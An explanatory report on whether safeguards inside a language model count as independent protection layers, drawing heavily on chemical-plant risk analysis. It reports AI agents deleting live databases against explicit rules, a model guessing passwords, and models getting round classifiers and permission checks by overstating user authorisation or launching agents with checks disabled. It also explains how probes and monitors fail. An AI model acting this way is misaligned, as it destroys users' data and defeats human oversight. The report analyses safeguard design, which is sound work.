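# Whether brakes built into an AI model count as independent layers of protection

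## Protection layers and the brakes built into language models

Layered protection places several safeguards between a possible failure and the harm it could do, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations depend on it. No single safeguard has to be perfect, but the safeguards have to fail for different reasons. If one cause can disable all of them at once, they protect against it no better than a single safeguard would. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as Claude and Gemini, now describe their safety measures as layers. Some of these measures are internal brakes, which work through the model's own computations or monitor them. An internal brake therefore relies on the same neural network that produces the behaviour it has to stop, and it is an open question whether it counts as a separate layer.

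Suppose a company lets a coding agent administer its databases. A coding agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands as well as write text. Most of this agent's work is harmless, such as copying tables, repairing faulty entries and clearing out old test data, but it might one day delete live customer records without authority. The developer has trained the model to refuse unapproved destructive commands, and the company's database server separately holds every deletion until an employee confirms it. If the training fails, the deletion still needs an employee's confirmation. If the company replaced the server's check with a second safeguard inside the model, whatever led the model to attempt the deletion might also have disabled that safeguard, so an engineer could no longer treat the training and the second safeguard as independent layers. All figures for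 this company in this report are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the firm's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting some stored data, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to send a single command to Railway, the firm's cloud provider. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

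PocketOS did have safeguards. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but an agent receives such rules as text, and they have no effect unless the model acts on them. The rules therefore depended on the same model that failed. The backups were stored so close to the main database that the same command erased both. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps disaster backups in addition to its users' own, so evidently the agent could not reach every copy. Nolan (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of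 TV Show*).

### Why engineers multiply

Process safety engineers, who work to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, examine one hazard scenario at a time. A scenario is a specific path from a first failure, called the initiating event, to a harm. A common tool is layer of protection analysis, which several chemical companies developed in the 1990s. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event happens and multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer fails to act when needed. Suppose the database agent attempts an unauthorised deletion once a year, and its refusal training and the server's approval check each fail one time in ten. The company then loses records 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once in a hundred years.

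Counting shows why the multiplication works. A hundred years bring a hundred attempted deletions. The refusal training stops ninety and lets ten through. The approval check faces those ten, stops nine and misses one. That last step assumes that the check does as well on these ten attempts as it would on any others. If the check fails in exactly the cases where the training fails, all ten get through, the company loses its records once in ten years, and the second layer has bought nothing. In general:

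*harm per year = initiating events per year × P(first layer fails) × P(second layer fails, given that the first has failed)*

The last factor equals the second layer's ordinary failure rate, here 0.1, if the layers are independent, and 1 if they are completely dependent. Testing each layer separately can't show which is the case, because the approval check would fail on about ten attempts in a hundred either way. The two cases differ only in whether those ten include the attempts that the first layer also fails to stop.

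Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if they were independent, and one time in ten if their failures coincided perfectly. Dung and Mai compare seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the conditions affect several techniques at once. The comparison is theoretical, and identifies plausible overlaps without measuring them.

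Industrial analysts decide separately for each accident scenario whether a safeguard counts as an independent layer of protection. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, works through the overfilling of a petrol tank. The tank has a level gauge, an alarm that takes its reading from the gauge, an automatic shut-off that works separately from the gauge, and a field worker who checks the level by other means. When operators open the wrong valves and send fuel to a full tank, Chambers multiplies the risk by 0.1 for each of the alarm, the shut-off and the worker, so together they cut it a thousandfold. When the gauge sticks, the alarm fails too, so Chambers enters 1 for the alarm instead of 0.1. The alarm then earns no credit, which is the risk reduction an analyst may claim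 for a safeguard, and the other two safeguards cut the risk only a hundredfold.

The rule also covers people. An analyst may not count on an operator to stop an accident that the same operator's mistake began, according to *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by the consultancy Primatech. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), the first two of whom helped originate the method, call independence its most important rule. They warn that the simple multiplication is valid only if analysts follow the rules, and that even then it gives only the order of magnitude of the risk. For layers that depend on each other, they require fault trees or event trees, which can trace shared causes through a system.

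A brake that takes its reading from inside a language model is like the alarm on the gauge. It may work well when the trouble starts elsewhere, such as with a malicious user, and still deserve no credit as an independent layer when the trouble starts in the model. The comparison is imperfect because a stuck gauge gives its alarm no useful information, while a model that is about to do harm may still carry signs of it in its internal numbers.

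### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large calculation. Its weights are stored numbers, often billions of them, which training adjusts little by little until the model produces useful output. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of activations for every token at each stage of the calculation. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes activations as intermediate computations, normally "used, then discarded". The database agent's weights stay the same from one task to the next, while its activations change with every line it reads.

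Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. It changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones. A developer might fine-tune a model to refuse destructive commands, and the company might later fine-tune the same model on its own database scripts to improve its routine work. This later training can affect the refusals even if nobody intends it to. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) describes a related problem for safeguards that read activations: the updated model may compute different activations, while the safeguard is still fitted to the old ones.

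Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to build and test a system and the inputs it receives in use. It can be as ordinary as a change in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. The database agent might work for hours and build up a record of commands far longer than anything in its safety training.

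A model deceives when its output gives people or monitoring software a false belief in service of a goal the model is pursuing. This definition describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. An agent that deletes live records because it mistook them for test data has made a mistake, whereas one that labels live records as test data so that an employee will approve their deletion has deceived the employee. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed instead of verifying, which would make its case a mistake, though a model's account of itself is weak evidence about what it computed. The distinction matters for layered protection because a deceptive agent may work against each remaining safeguard in turn, while a mistaken one has no reason to defeat them.

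### Internal brakes and external controls

An internal brake is a mechanism that uses a model's own weights or activations to detect, halt or divert harmful behaviour. There are three kinds:

- A trained-in brake is a change to the weights that makes the model refuse or break off, as with refusal training or with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful material.
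- An activation edit is a change that outside code makes to the activations while the model runs, for instance to steer the output away from a subject.
- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and raises an alarm on which other software can act.

External controls operate outside the model's computation. A permission gate checks whether the agent's account has the right to run a command before the command reaches the database. A separate classifier, usually another language model, reads the agent's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated environment, where deletions don't affect live data. Human approval holds an action until a person confirms it. PocketOS's test environment served as a rough sandbox, but the stray token gave the agent a way to reach live data from inside it, and there was no permission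 gate or human approval to prevent this.

Developers generally combine the two sorts. Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which takes place outside the live exchange. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such monitoring for most of the company's internal use of agents, as well as classifiers that run over Claude's inputs and outputs in real time. Of these, only safety training is clearly internal to the model. The word "classifier" can mean either sort, because a probe is also a classifier.

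Probes are hard to classify because the probe and the software that responds to its alarm are separate pieces of code, but everything the probe reads comes from the model. Anthropic gives two reasons for considering this an advantage. First, an attacker can craft an input that tricks the model's final output, but manipulating its internal representations is much harder. Second, in Anthropic's tests, the probe and the external classifier each caught things the other missed, and layers must differ in this way for their failure rates to multiply. But the tests involved people trying to extract dangerous information from the model, and in that scenario the model is not the first part to fail.

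### Internal brakes in use by 2026

Until recently, mainly researchers had reason to ask how much credit a probe deserves. By 2026 widely used products had probes among their safeguards, largely because probes are cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a second, comparably capable language model can double the cost of the service, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. Their findings informed Google's use of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, where the probes screen for requests to help with cyberattacks. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that lets anyone who hosts a model run probes during live use. A probe can abort a request before the model produces its next token, and the operator can choose whether the request proceeds or stops if the probe times out.

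Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a public report on the model's testing and safeguards, describes a two-stage defence against cyber misuse. A probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a separate language-model classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. The two stages are not layers whose miss rates an analyst can multiply as above, because an exchange that the probe fails to flag never reaches the classifier.

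The design follows *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works across the whole range of forbidden questions. Anthropic reports 198,000 attempts and one high-risk vulnerability, and says the design adds about 1 percent to the computing required. These are strong results against outside attackers, but they don't show how well the same probe would work when nobody is attacking and the model starts the harm by itself, as the database agent did.

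The commercial use of activation edits is less well documented. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a plan that Anthropic announced in June 2026 to make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier AI. The possible methods included steering vectors, which shift a model's activations in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and planned not to tell the affected users. It withdrew the measure within 48 hours.

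Meanwhile, models have taken on work in which a failure does direct damage. Agents now hold real credentials and run under permission checks, and their developers have seen them get round those checks. During internal use of Opus 5, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a database agent that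 produced ten thousand responses a year would do this about once a year. These controls were external to the model, yet the model itself tried to get past them, so being external is not enough to make a control independent of the model.

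## What process safety requires of an independent layer

In layer of protection analysis, an independent protection layer is a device, system or action that can stop a scenario before it causes harm, independently of the initiating event and of every other layer in that scenario. The definition comes from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, which in 2001 published the book that set out the method.

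The definition does not mention location, so even a safeguard at the far end of a plant fails the test if it needs the electricity supply whose loss started the incident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes independence as a system's ability to act alone, without depending on or being influenced by other protective measures, control systems or common utilities. A safeguard therefore falls short if it needs something that the first failure has taken away, or if another system can switch it off.

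The analyst also has to decide what belongs to the layer. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) includes everything the safeguard needs to act: the sensor, the narrow pipe that connects it to the process, the valve that isolates it for maintenance and any bypass around it. Two shutdown devices with separate sensors therefore count as a single layer if closing one isolating valve can cut both sensors off from the process. Bridges and Casarez add that reliability calculations usually include fewer components, and so leave out some of the parts that fail.

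### The seven attributes

Independence is one of seven core attributes that AIChE lists for a protection layer. Following the definitions that Primatech gives for most of them, they are:

- Independence: the safeguard works whatever started the scenario and whichever other layers have failed.
- Functionality: it can stop the scenario under real operating conditions, in every mode of operation in which the scenario can occur, and in time.
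- Integrity: given its design and upkeep, it reduces the risk by as much as the analyst claims.
- Reliability: it keeps working to its specification for a stated period.
- Auditability: engineers can check, by inspection, testing and records, that it does what they claim.
- Access security: locks, passwords and procedures make accidental or unauthorised changes to it unlikely.
- Management of change: people review, document and approve any modification to the safeguard or the surrounding process before they make it.

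Integrity and reliability overlap. Roughly, integrity concerns whether the safeguard acts when a demand comes, and reliability concerns how long it stays able to.

A worksheet in Bridges and Casarez's paper puts several of these attributes to use. About once in ten years, a false reading of low level stops the pumps that feed a reactor. Hot liquid at 1,200 pounds per square inch can then run backwards out of the reactor and burst the drum that supplies the pumps. The worksheet considers five safeguards:

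| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand credited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | No credit | It responds to low flow by opening a return line, which is the wrong action here |
| Operators | No credit | The drum can burst within seconds |
| Two check valves, which let liquid through in one direction only | No credit | Nobody inspects or tests them |
| Automatic shut-off valve | 0.1 | It closes when two sensors both read low flow |
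| Two relief valves, either of which is enough | 0.001 | No isolating valve can block them |

The drum should therefore burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in a hundred thousand years. None of the first three safeguards in the worksheet is rejected for lack of independence. The control system and the operators lack functionality. The check valves are the obvious device for stopping reverse flow and may be in perfect order, but without inspection nobody can justify a figure for them.

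Isolating valves matter because maintenance workers sometimes leave them closed. Bridges and Casarez report that, according to site data, the chance of this is between 0.01 and 0.04. A relief valve behind an isolating valve can't be credited with a failure probability of 0.01, however well it is made, because a closed isolating valve would stop it from releasing pressure at least that often.

The same standard applies to people. If a company claims that operators will fail to answer an alarm one time in ten, its drill records must show them responding correctly and fast enough at least 90 percent of the time. For a claim of one failure in a hundred, the figure is 99 percent. An audit then checks the drills and the records, typically after one year and then every five years.

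### One safeguard in different scenarios

Suppose an alarm alerts an operator that a tank is overfilling, and the operator has half an hour to close a valve. HSE gives 0.1 as the usual chance that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the lowest a company can achieve with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a worn-out pump regulator caused the overfilling, the analyst can use 0.1 and credit the operator with a tenfold reduction in risk.

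If the same operator caused the overfilling by opening the wrong valve, the operator's response to the alarm gets no credit, even though the alarm, the valve and the half-hour are unchanged. An operator who believes that the tank is closed off may well assume the alarm is false. If fatigue or poor training caused the first mistake, it will still be present half an hour later. Operators often catch their own slips, so giving no credit probably understates their value, but it avoids having to estimate how often a confused person will recognise the confusion.

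Bridges and Casarez show the same reversal in a study of a petrochemical plant with twelve spherical storage tanks. When a misdirected flow threatens to overfill the tanks, the study credits the operators' level readings and high-level alarm with a failure probability of 0.1. In another scenario, the operators fail to switch away from a tank before it runs low. The study gives the ordinary level reading and low-level alarm no credit in this case and marks them as "part of the cause", because the operators were already relying on that reading when they made their mistake.

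The study does list the operators' response to a second low-level alarm as a possible independent layer, provided that each operator practises it once a year. This alarm takes its reading from the separate shutdown system and leaves the operators more than an hour to act. Crediting this response is hard to reconcile with the rule against crediting the same operator, unless a different person answers the second alarm. Analysts seem willing to make exceptions to the rule when operators have plenty of time and a separate source of information.

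Equipment can lose its credit in the same way, as the alarm on Chambers's petrol tank did when the gauge stuck. Where one cause can disable two safeguards, Primatech advises analysts to credit only one. They can credit either the one more likely to fail, which is the cautious choice, or the one that has to act first.

### How much credit a control system can earn

Most process plants have two sets of automatic equipment. The basic process control system keeps flows, levels and temperatures near their targets. The safety instrumented system takes no action until a measurement passes a danger limit, then shuts the process down. IEC 61511, an international standard for these safety systems, limits the credit that analysts may claim for the ordinary control system.

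These limits are the closest engineering parallel to the question about brakes inside a model. The control system runs the plant, and accidents often start with its failures. Engineers still like to put protective functions in it because it already has the sensors and computing power those functions need.

IEC 61511 has had two editions, and their clause numbers differ. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reproduces Part 1 of the first edition without changes. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) lists the second edition, from 2016, as current, with an amendment from 2017. IEC 61511 applies a broader standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a new edition of IEC 61508 should appear in early 2027.

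Clause 9.4.2 of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required the risk reduction factor claimed for an ordinary control system to be below 10. Clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition allows a factor of exactly 10, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. Under clause 9.4.3 of the 2003 edition, a company that wanted to claim more had to design the control system to the safety standard. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that the 2016 edition also requires the company to manage the system to that standard. Even if an ordinary control system acted correctly in 999 out of 1,000 tests, the analyst could still claim a factor of only 10.

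Clause 8.2.2 of the standard's 2003 edition also does not allow analysts to assume that an ordinary control system causes a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years.

Companies could avoid these limits by building the whole control system to the safety standard, but they rarely do. Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, says this generally makes a plant impossible to run. Operators adjust the control system's targets all the time, and each adjustment would need formal approval.

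The 2016 edition also limits how many layers an analyst may place in an ordinary control system. Under clause 9.3.4, the analyst may claim one such layer if a failure of the control system started the scenario, and two if something else did. Kenexis illustrates the rule with a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a gas-fired furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system offers two protections. It turns the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops, and it sounds an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so that an operator can act.

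If the flow drops because a pump with its own manual switch breaks down, the control system had no part in the failure, so the analyst may credit both the alarm and the function that turns down the flame, and claim a hundredfold reduction. If the flow drops because the control system itself failed, the analyst may credit only one. It usually has to be the alarm, because the function that turns down the flame reads the same flow sensor as the failed control loop.

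Strict independence would allow either the initiating event or a single layer in a scenario to pass through the control system, but not both. According to Kenexis, the committee found this too restrictive. Its own fault tree analyses supported a looser rule. If two protections share only a central processor, and have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and output devices, together they can reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000, because the shared processor fails too often.

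The standard treats independence as a matter of degree. Clause 9.3.5 of the 2016 edition requires each control-system layer to be independent and separate enough from the initiating source, and from any other such layer, that anything they share does not undermine the claimed risk reduction. A small claimed reduction can allow some sharing that a large one would rule out. The notes to the clause list what to examine, including processors, networks, application programs, engineering tools and the switches that bypass a safeguard.

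HSE is stricter in guidance it wrote while parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts. It advises analysts to treat control system failure as part of the sequence that starts the hazard, and not to count the system as a means of reducing risk. Under this guidance, neither of the fired heater's control-system protections would receive separate credit, even after a pump breakdown.

### Why a hot backup does not count

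Many plants give the control system a hot backup, a second controller that takes over when the first one fails. Under a note to clause 9.3.5 of the 2016 edition, the backup does not count as an extra layer because the two controllers share a backplane (the circuit board that connects their modules), firmware, diagnostics and the mechanism that transfers control between them.

The backup also takes over only if the system detects that the first controller has failed. If the first controller produces wrong outputs without triggering a fault signal, it stays in control and the working backup does nothing. Kenexis contrasts this with a safety controller, in which duplicate processors all do the same work continuously and compare their results. A hot backup is useful because it keeps the plant running through detected failures, but it doesn't help with undetected ones, which are the main danger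 for a protection layer.

### Shared parts and programming access

Sharing a part is most dangerous when its failure both creates the need for protection and prevents the response. Suppose the fired heater has a single fuel valve, which the control system uses to adjust the flame and the safety system uses to put it out. If the valve sticks open, the control system can no longer turn the flame down, and the heater gets too hot. The safety system detects the heat and signals the valve to close, but the valve is stuck. The chance of finding the valve stuck may be very small on an ordinary day, but it is certain in this scenario because the stuck valve caused the overheating.

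Clause 11.2.10 of the 2003 edition prohibits this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The analysis has to show that the shared part fails rarely enough, because the safety function may offer no protection when that part fails. Kenexis describes clause 11.2.10 of the 2016 edition as requiring numerical proof by fault tree.

Sharing a device is less harmful when its failure would not upset the process. For example, a safety sensor might also send its reading to a screen in the control room. If the sensor fails, the screen is wrong and the safety function no longer works, but the process carries on normally, so engineers have a chance to find the fault before anyone needs the protection. Clause 11.2.10 applies only where failure of the shared device would upset the process and require the safety function to act.

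People can also defeat a safety function by changing software, without any part breaking. For a system that runs both safety and non-safety functions, Note 2 to clause 11.2.2 of the 2003 edition, as printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. For example, a technician editing a production recipe must not be able to disable the emergency shutdown, whether by accident or on purpose. The condition applies to what the access makes possible, so a record of harmless edits does not satisfy it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to this access is fine-tuning, which can change the same weights that hold a trained-in brake.

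Clause 11.2.2 offers another way to comply. In the 2016 edition, any hardware or software that can impair a safety function counts as part of the safety system and must meet the strictest requirement of any function it can affect. Kenexis gives the example of an alarm that compares a valve's actual position with its commanded position. The alarm is not a safety function, but engineers often run it on the safety system's hardware. They can either show that its failure can't interfere with the shutdown or build and test the alarm to the same standard as the shutdown.

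The 2016 edition also added duties that preserve independence after the plant starts up. Companies must assess the safety system's vulnerability to deliberate attacks and to human error. They must also have procedures for identifying changes elsewhere, such as a redesign of the control system, that affect what the safety system has to do.

How hard it is to demonstrate independence depends on the architecture. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, describes four arrangements of control and safety systems, from the least shared to the most:

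- In an air-gapped arrangement, the two systems have separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, and often separate suppliers.
- In an interfaced arrangement, a simple data link connects them.
- In an integrated arrangement, they keep separate controllers but share a network, and sometimes the workstation from which engineers program both.
- In a common arrangement, both functions run in the same controller, and possibly on the same processor.

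All four are available with outside certification to IEC 61508, so the last is unusual but not forbidden. In the first two, the separation is self-evident. In the common arrangement, engineers have to rely on software to keep the safety program apart from the control program, and the association warns that independence is harder to demonstrate. A trained-in brake is even less separate, because it has no program of its own to isolate.

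### Redundancy, diversity and physical separation

Designers make layers more independent by duplicating devices, using different kinds of device and keeping them apart. Each measure leaves some shared causes of failure in place, so none is the same as independence.

| Property | Meaning | Example | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several devices do the same job | Three identical pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown | Sticky material plugs the connections to all three |
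| Diversity | Devices do the job by different means | A spring-loaded relief valve backs up an electronic pressure trip | The same material plugs both the valve and the trip's sensor |
| Physical separation | Devices are apart from one another | Two safety controllers are in different buildings | Both run a program containing the same error |
| Independence | Neither the initiating event nor another layer's failure stops the device from working | A relief valve that needs no electricity protects a vessel during a power cut | In another scenario, the initiating event disables the valve itself |

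Each of the first three measures protects against particular causes of failure. HSE recommends redundancy against random hardware faults, which affect one device at a time. Diversity helps against common mode failures, in which several devices fail in the same way, such as through a design error repeated in every unit. HSE calls duplicate control processors of the same design "extremely vulnerable" to common mode failure, even when each monitors the other. Diversity does not help against random faults, because devices of different makes wear out at random just as identical ones do. Physical separation helps against local causes, such as a fire or electrical interference in one room.

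Both editions of IEC 61511 require designers to look directly for shared causes of failure, under clause 9.5 in 2003 and clause 9.4 in 2016. Designers must assess, by calculation or judgement, whether failures that affect several layers, or a layer and the control system, are rare enough for the overall protection the plant needs. The 2016 edition defines a common cause failure as several devices failing at the same time because of a single event, with none of the failures causing another. A stuck fuel valve that leaves a heater without its shutdown is a simpler case, because only one device fails.

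The standard's plugging example shows why a diagram of the equipment is not enough to establish independence. A relief valve and an electronic sensor have no parts in common and may be mounted well apart, but plugging can disable both. Kenexis makes the same point about two flow sensors with separate connections to one pipe. The sensors share no hardware, but the fluid can block both connections.

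Protective systems can also fail together because the same people maintain them. For example, one technician with a wrong calibration sheet could mis-set two sensors that have no parts in common. HSE includes maintenance procedures and personnel among the things that protective systems may share. The risk grows when a single supplier provides both the control system and the safety system, because the same team may then design, modify and maintain both. For such plants, The 61508 Association recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers.

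## How shared causes change the arithmetic of layered protection

When layers share a cause of failure, multiplying their failure rates makes a system look safer than it is, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Engineers have separate models for layers that share a cause with each other, for a layer that shares a cause with the initiating event, and for layers that share no parts but fail on the same difficult cases.

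All three models lead to a conditional miss rate, which is how often one safeguard fails in the cases where another has already failed. This rate is the last factor in the formula for harm per year. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) treats the main question about any defensive code as how likely it is to fail when the failures it is meant to catch occur.

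The rate at which a second safeguard misses attempts that the first has already missed is hard to measure, because a good first safeguard lets few attempts through to test the second. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without failing before an engineer can be 99 percent confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. By the same reasoning, 99 percent confidence that the second safeguard's conditional miss rate is at most 0.1 requires it to stop 44 such attempts in a row. If the first safeguard misses one attempt in a hundred, testers need about 4,400 attempts to collect those 44.

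### A cause that two layers share

The usual shortcut is the beta factor. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, if one channel of a system fails, the others have also failed because of a common cause. Take two layers that each fail with probability *p*. A share β of that probability comes from the common cause, and the rest comes from faults peculiar to each layer. Both layers fail if the common cause occurs, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons:

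*P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the probability that both layers miss is 0.02 + 0.08² ≈ 0.026, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. The second layer misses about 26% of the cases that the first layer misses, so it cuts the risk by a factor of just under four instead of ten.

The error is often worse for more reliable equipment. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the joint probability is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.0011, about eleven times the 0.0001 that independence would give. The layers share a smaller fraction of their failures than in the first example, but they are so unlikely to both fail from separate causes that the common cause accounts for over nine-tenths of the total.

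Littlewood cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. He also repeats a calculation for a three-component system that works as long as two components do and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components were independent, each could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each can fail only about 5 times.

Whether better components help depends on what happens to β as they improve. If β stays the same, halving *p* also halves the shared failures. But β rises if engineers remove only the separate faults. Suppose better maintenance cuts each layer's own failures from 0.08 to 0.01 and leaves the common cause at 0.02. Each layer's failure rate falls from 10 percent to 3 percent, but the common cause still makes both fail together 2 percent of the time, so β rises from 0.2 to 0.67. Further work on the layers' own faults cannot bring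 the rate of joint failure below 2 percent. Littlewood presents this as the worst case and says there is little hard evidence either way. An analyst who carries over a β from less reliable equipment may therefore be too optimistic.

### A cause shared with the initiating event

The beta factor does not cover a layer that fails for the same reason it was needed, like the alarm on Chambers's stuck gauge. For such a layer, the analyst needs the shared-failure fraction *s*, the share of initiating events whose cause also disables the layer.

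Suppose the database agent attempts 100 unauthorised deletions. In 30 of them, whatever led to the attempt has also disabled the refusal training. Perhaps the company fine-tuned the model on old clean-up scripts, and the model both picked up the habit of deleting records and lost the habit of refusing to. All 30 get through. In the other 70 the training is in working order and fails one time in ten, so 7 more get through. The total is 37 out of 100, and the risk reduction factor is 100 ÷ 37 = 2.7. In general, the layer fails with certainty in a fraction *s* of cases and with its ordinary probability *p* in the rest:

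*risk reduction factor = 1 / (s + (1 − s)p)*

If the developer improved the training until it never failed in the 70 ordinary cases, the other 30 deletions would still get through, and the factor would rise only to 100 ÷ 30, or 3.3. No improvement in *p* can raise the factor above this limit, which is 1/*s*.

| Shared-failure fraction *s* | Factor if *p* = 0.1 | Factor if *p* = 0.01 | Factor if *p* = 0.001 | Ceiling |
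|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A small *s* matters most for a layer that would otherwise be very reliable. If one initiating event in a hundred disables a layer with *p* = 0.01, the layer's risk reduction falls by about half. If one in ten disables a layer with *p* = 0.001, the layer reduces risk by slightly less than a factor of 10, the IEC 61511 limit for an ordinary control system.

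Adding a second layer of the same kind provides little extra protection. If the same 30 events disable both layers, and the two are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.307. The second layer raises the risk reduction factor from 2.7 to 3.3, while an analyst who assumed independence would expect 27.

Chambers treated the stuck gauge as a separate scenario, in which *s* is 1 and the alarm gets no credit. Splitting scenarios this way is better than using an average, provided the analyst can name the causes in advance and estimate how often each occurs. The fraction *s* is for causes the analyst can't separate, and it changes with the mixture of events it describes. Ordinary testing can also miss *s*, because testers who order a healthy model to delete records and count its refusals are measuring *p*. To estimate *s*, they would need cases in which the model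 attempted the deletion on its own.

### Inputs that are hard for every program

Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing any parts. Computer scientists learned this from studying N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Identical copies would contain identical mistakes, so the hope was that separate teams would make different ones.

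Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was too simple. They gave each input a number, which later writers call its difficulty: the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on that input. If an input has difficulty 0.3, two separately written programs each fail on it with probability 0.3, and both fail with probability 0.3², or 0.09. To get the overall rate of joint failure, one averages these squares over all the inputs the system will meet. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the numbers spread. Therefore:

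*P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty*

Suppose 90 percent of inputs have difficulty 0.01 and 10 percent have difficulty 0.91. Each program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10 percent of inputs. Both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3 percent, where independence would give 1 percent. The conditional miss rate is 0.83. The failures overlap even though nobody copied anyone's work, because when the first program fails, the input is very probably one of the hard ones, and the second program will probably fail on it too.

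Separately written programs fail independently on average only if every input is equally hard. A low failure rate does not guarantee independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions fails about a hundred times less often, but assuming independence predicts an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times. Reaching one failure in a billion would take seventeen versions, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. On an input that defeats more than half of all programs, adding versions even makes a wrong majority more likely.

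The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that two teams might produce. A particular pair may do much better, and two programs that have no failing inputs in common will never fail together. But the result shows that we can't claim two programs fail independently just because the teams worked separately. Littlewood explains that a similar argument applies to hardware. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

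Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to forced diversity, in which managers require the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance gives way to the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other:

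*P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of the two difficulties*

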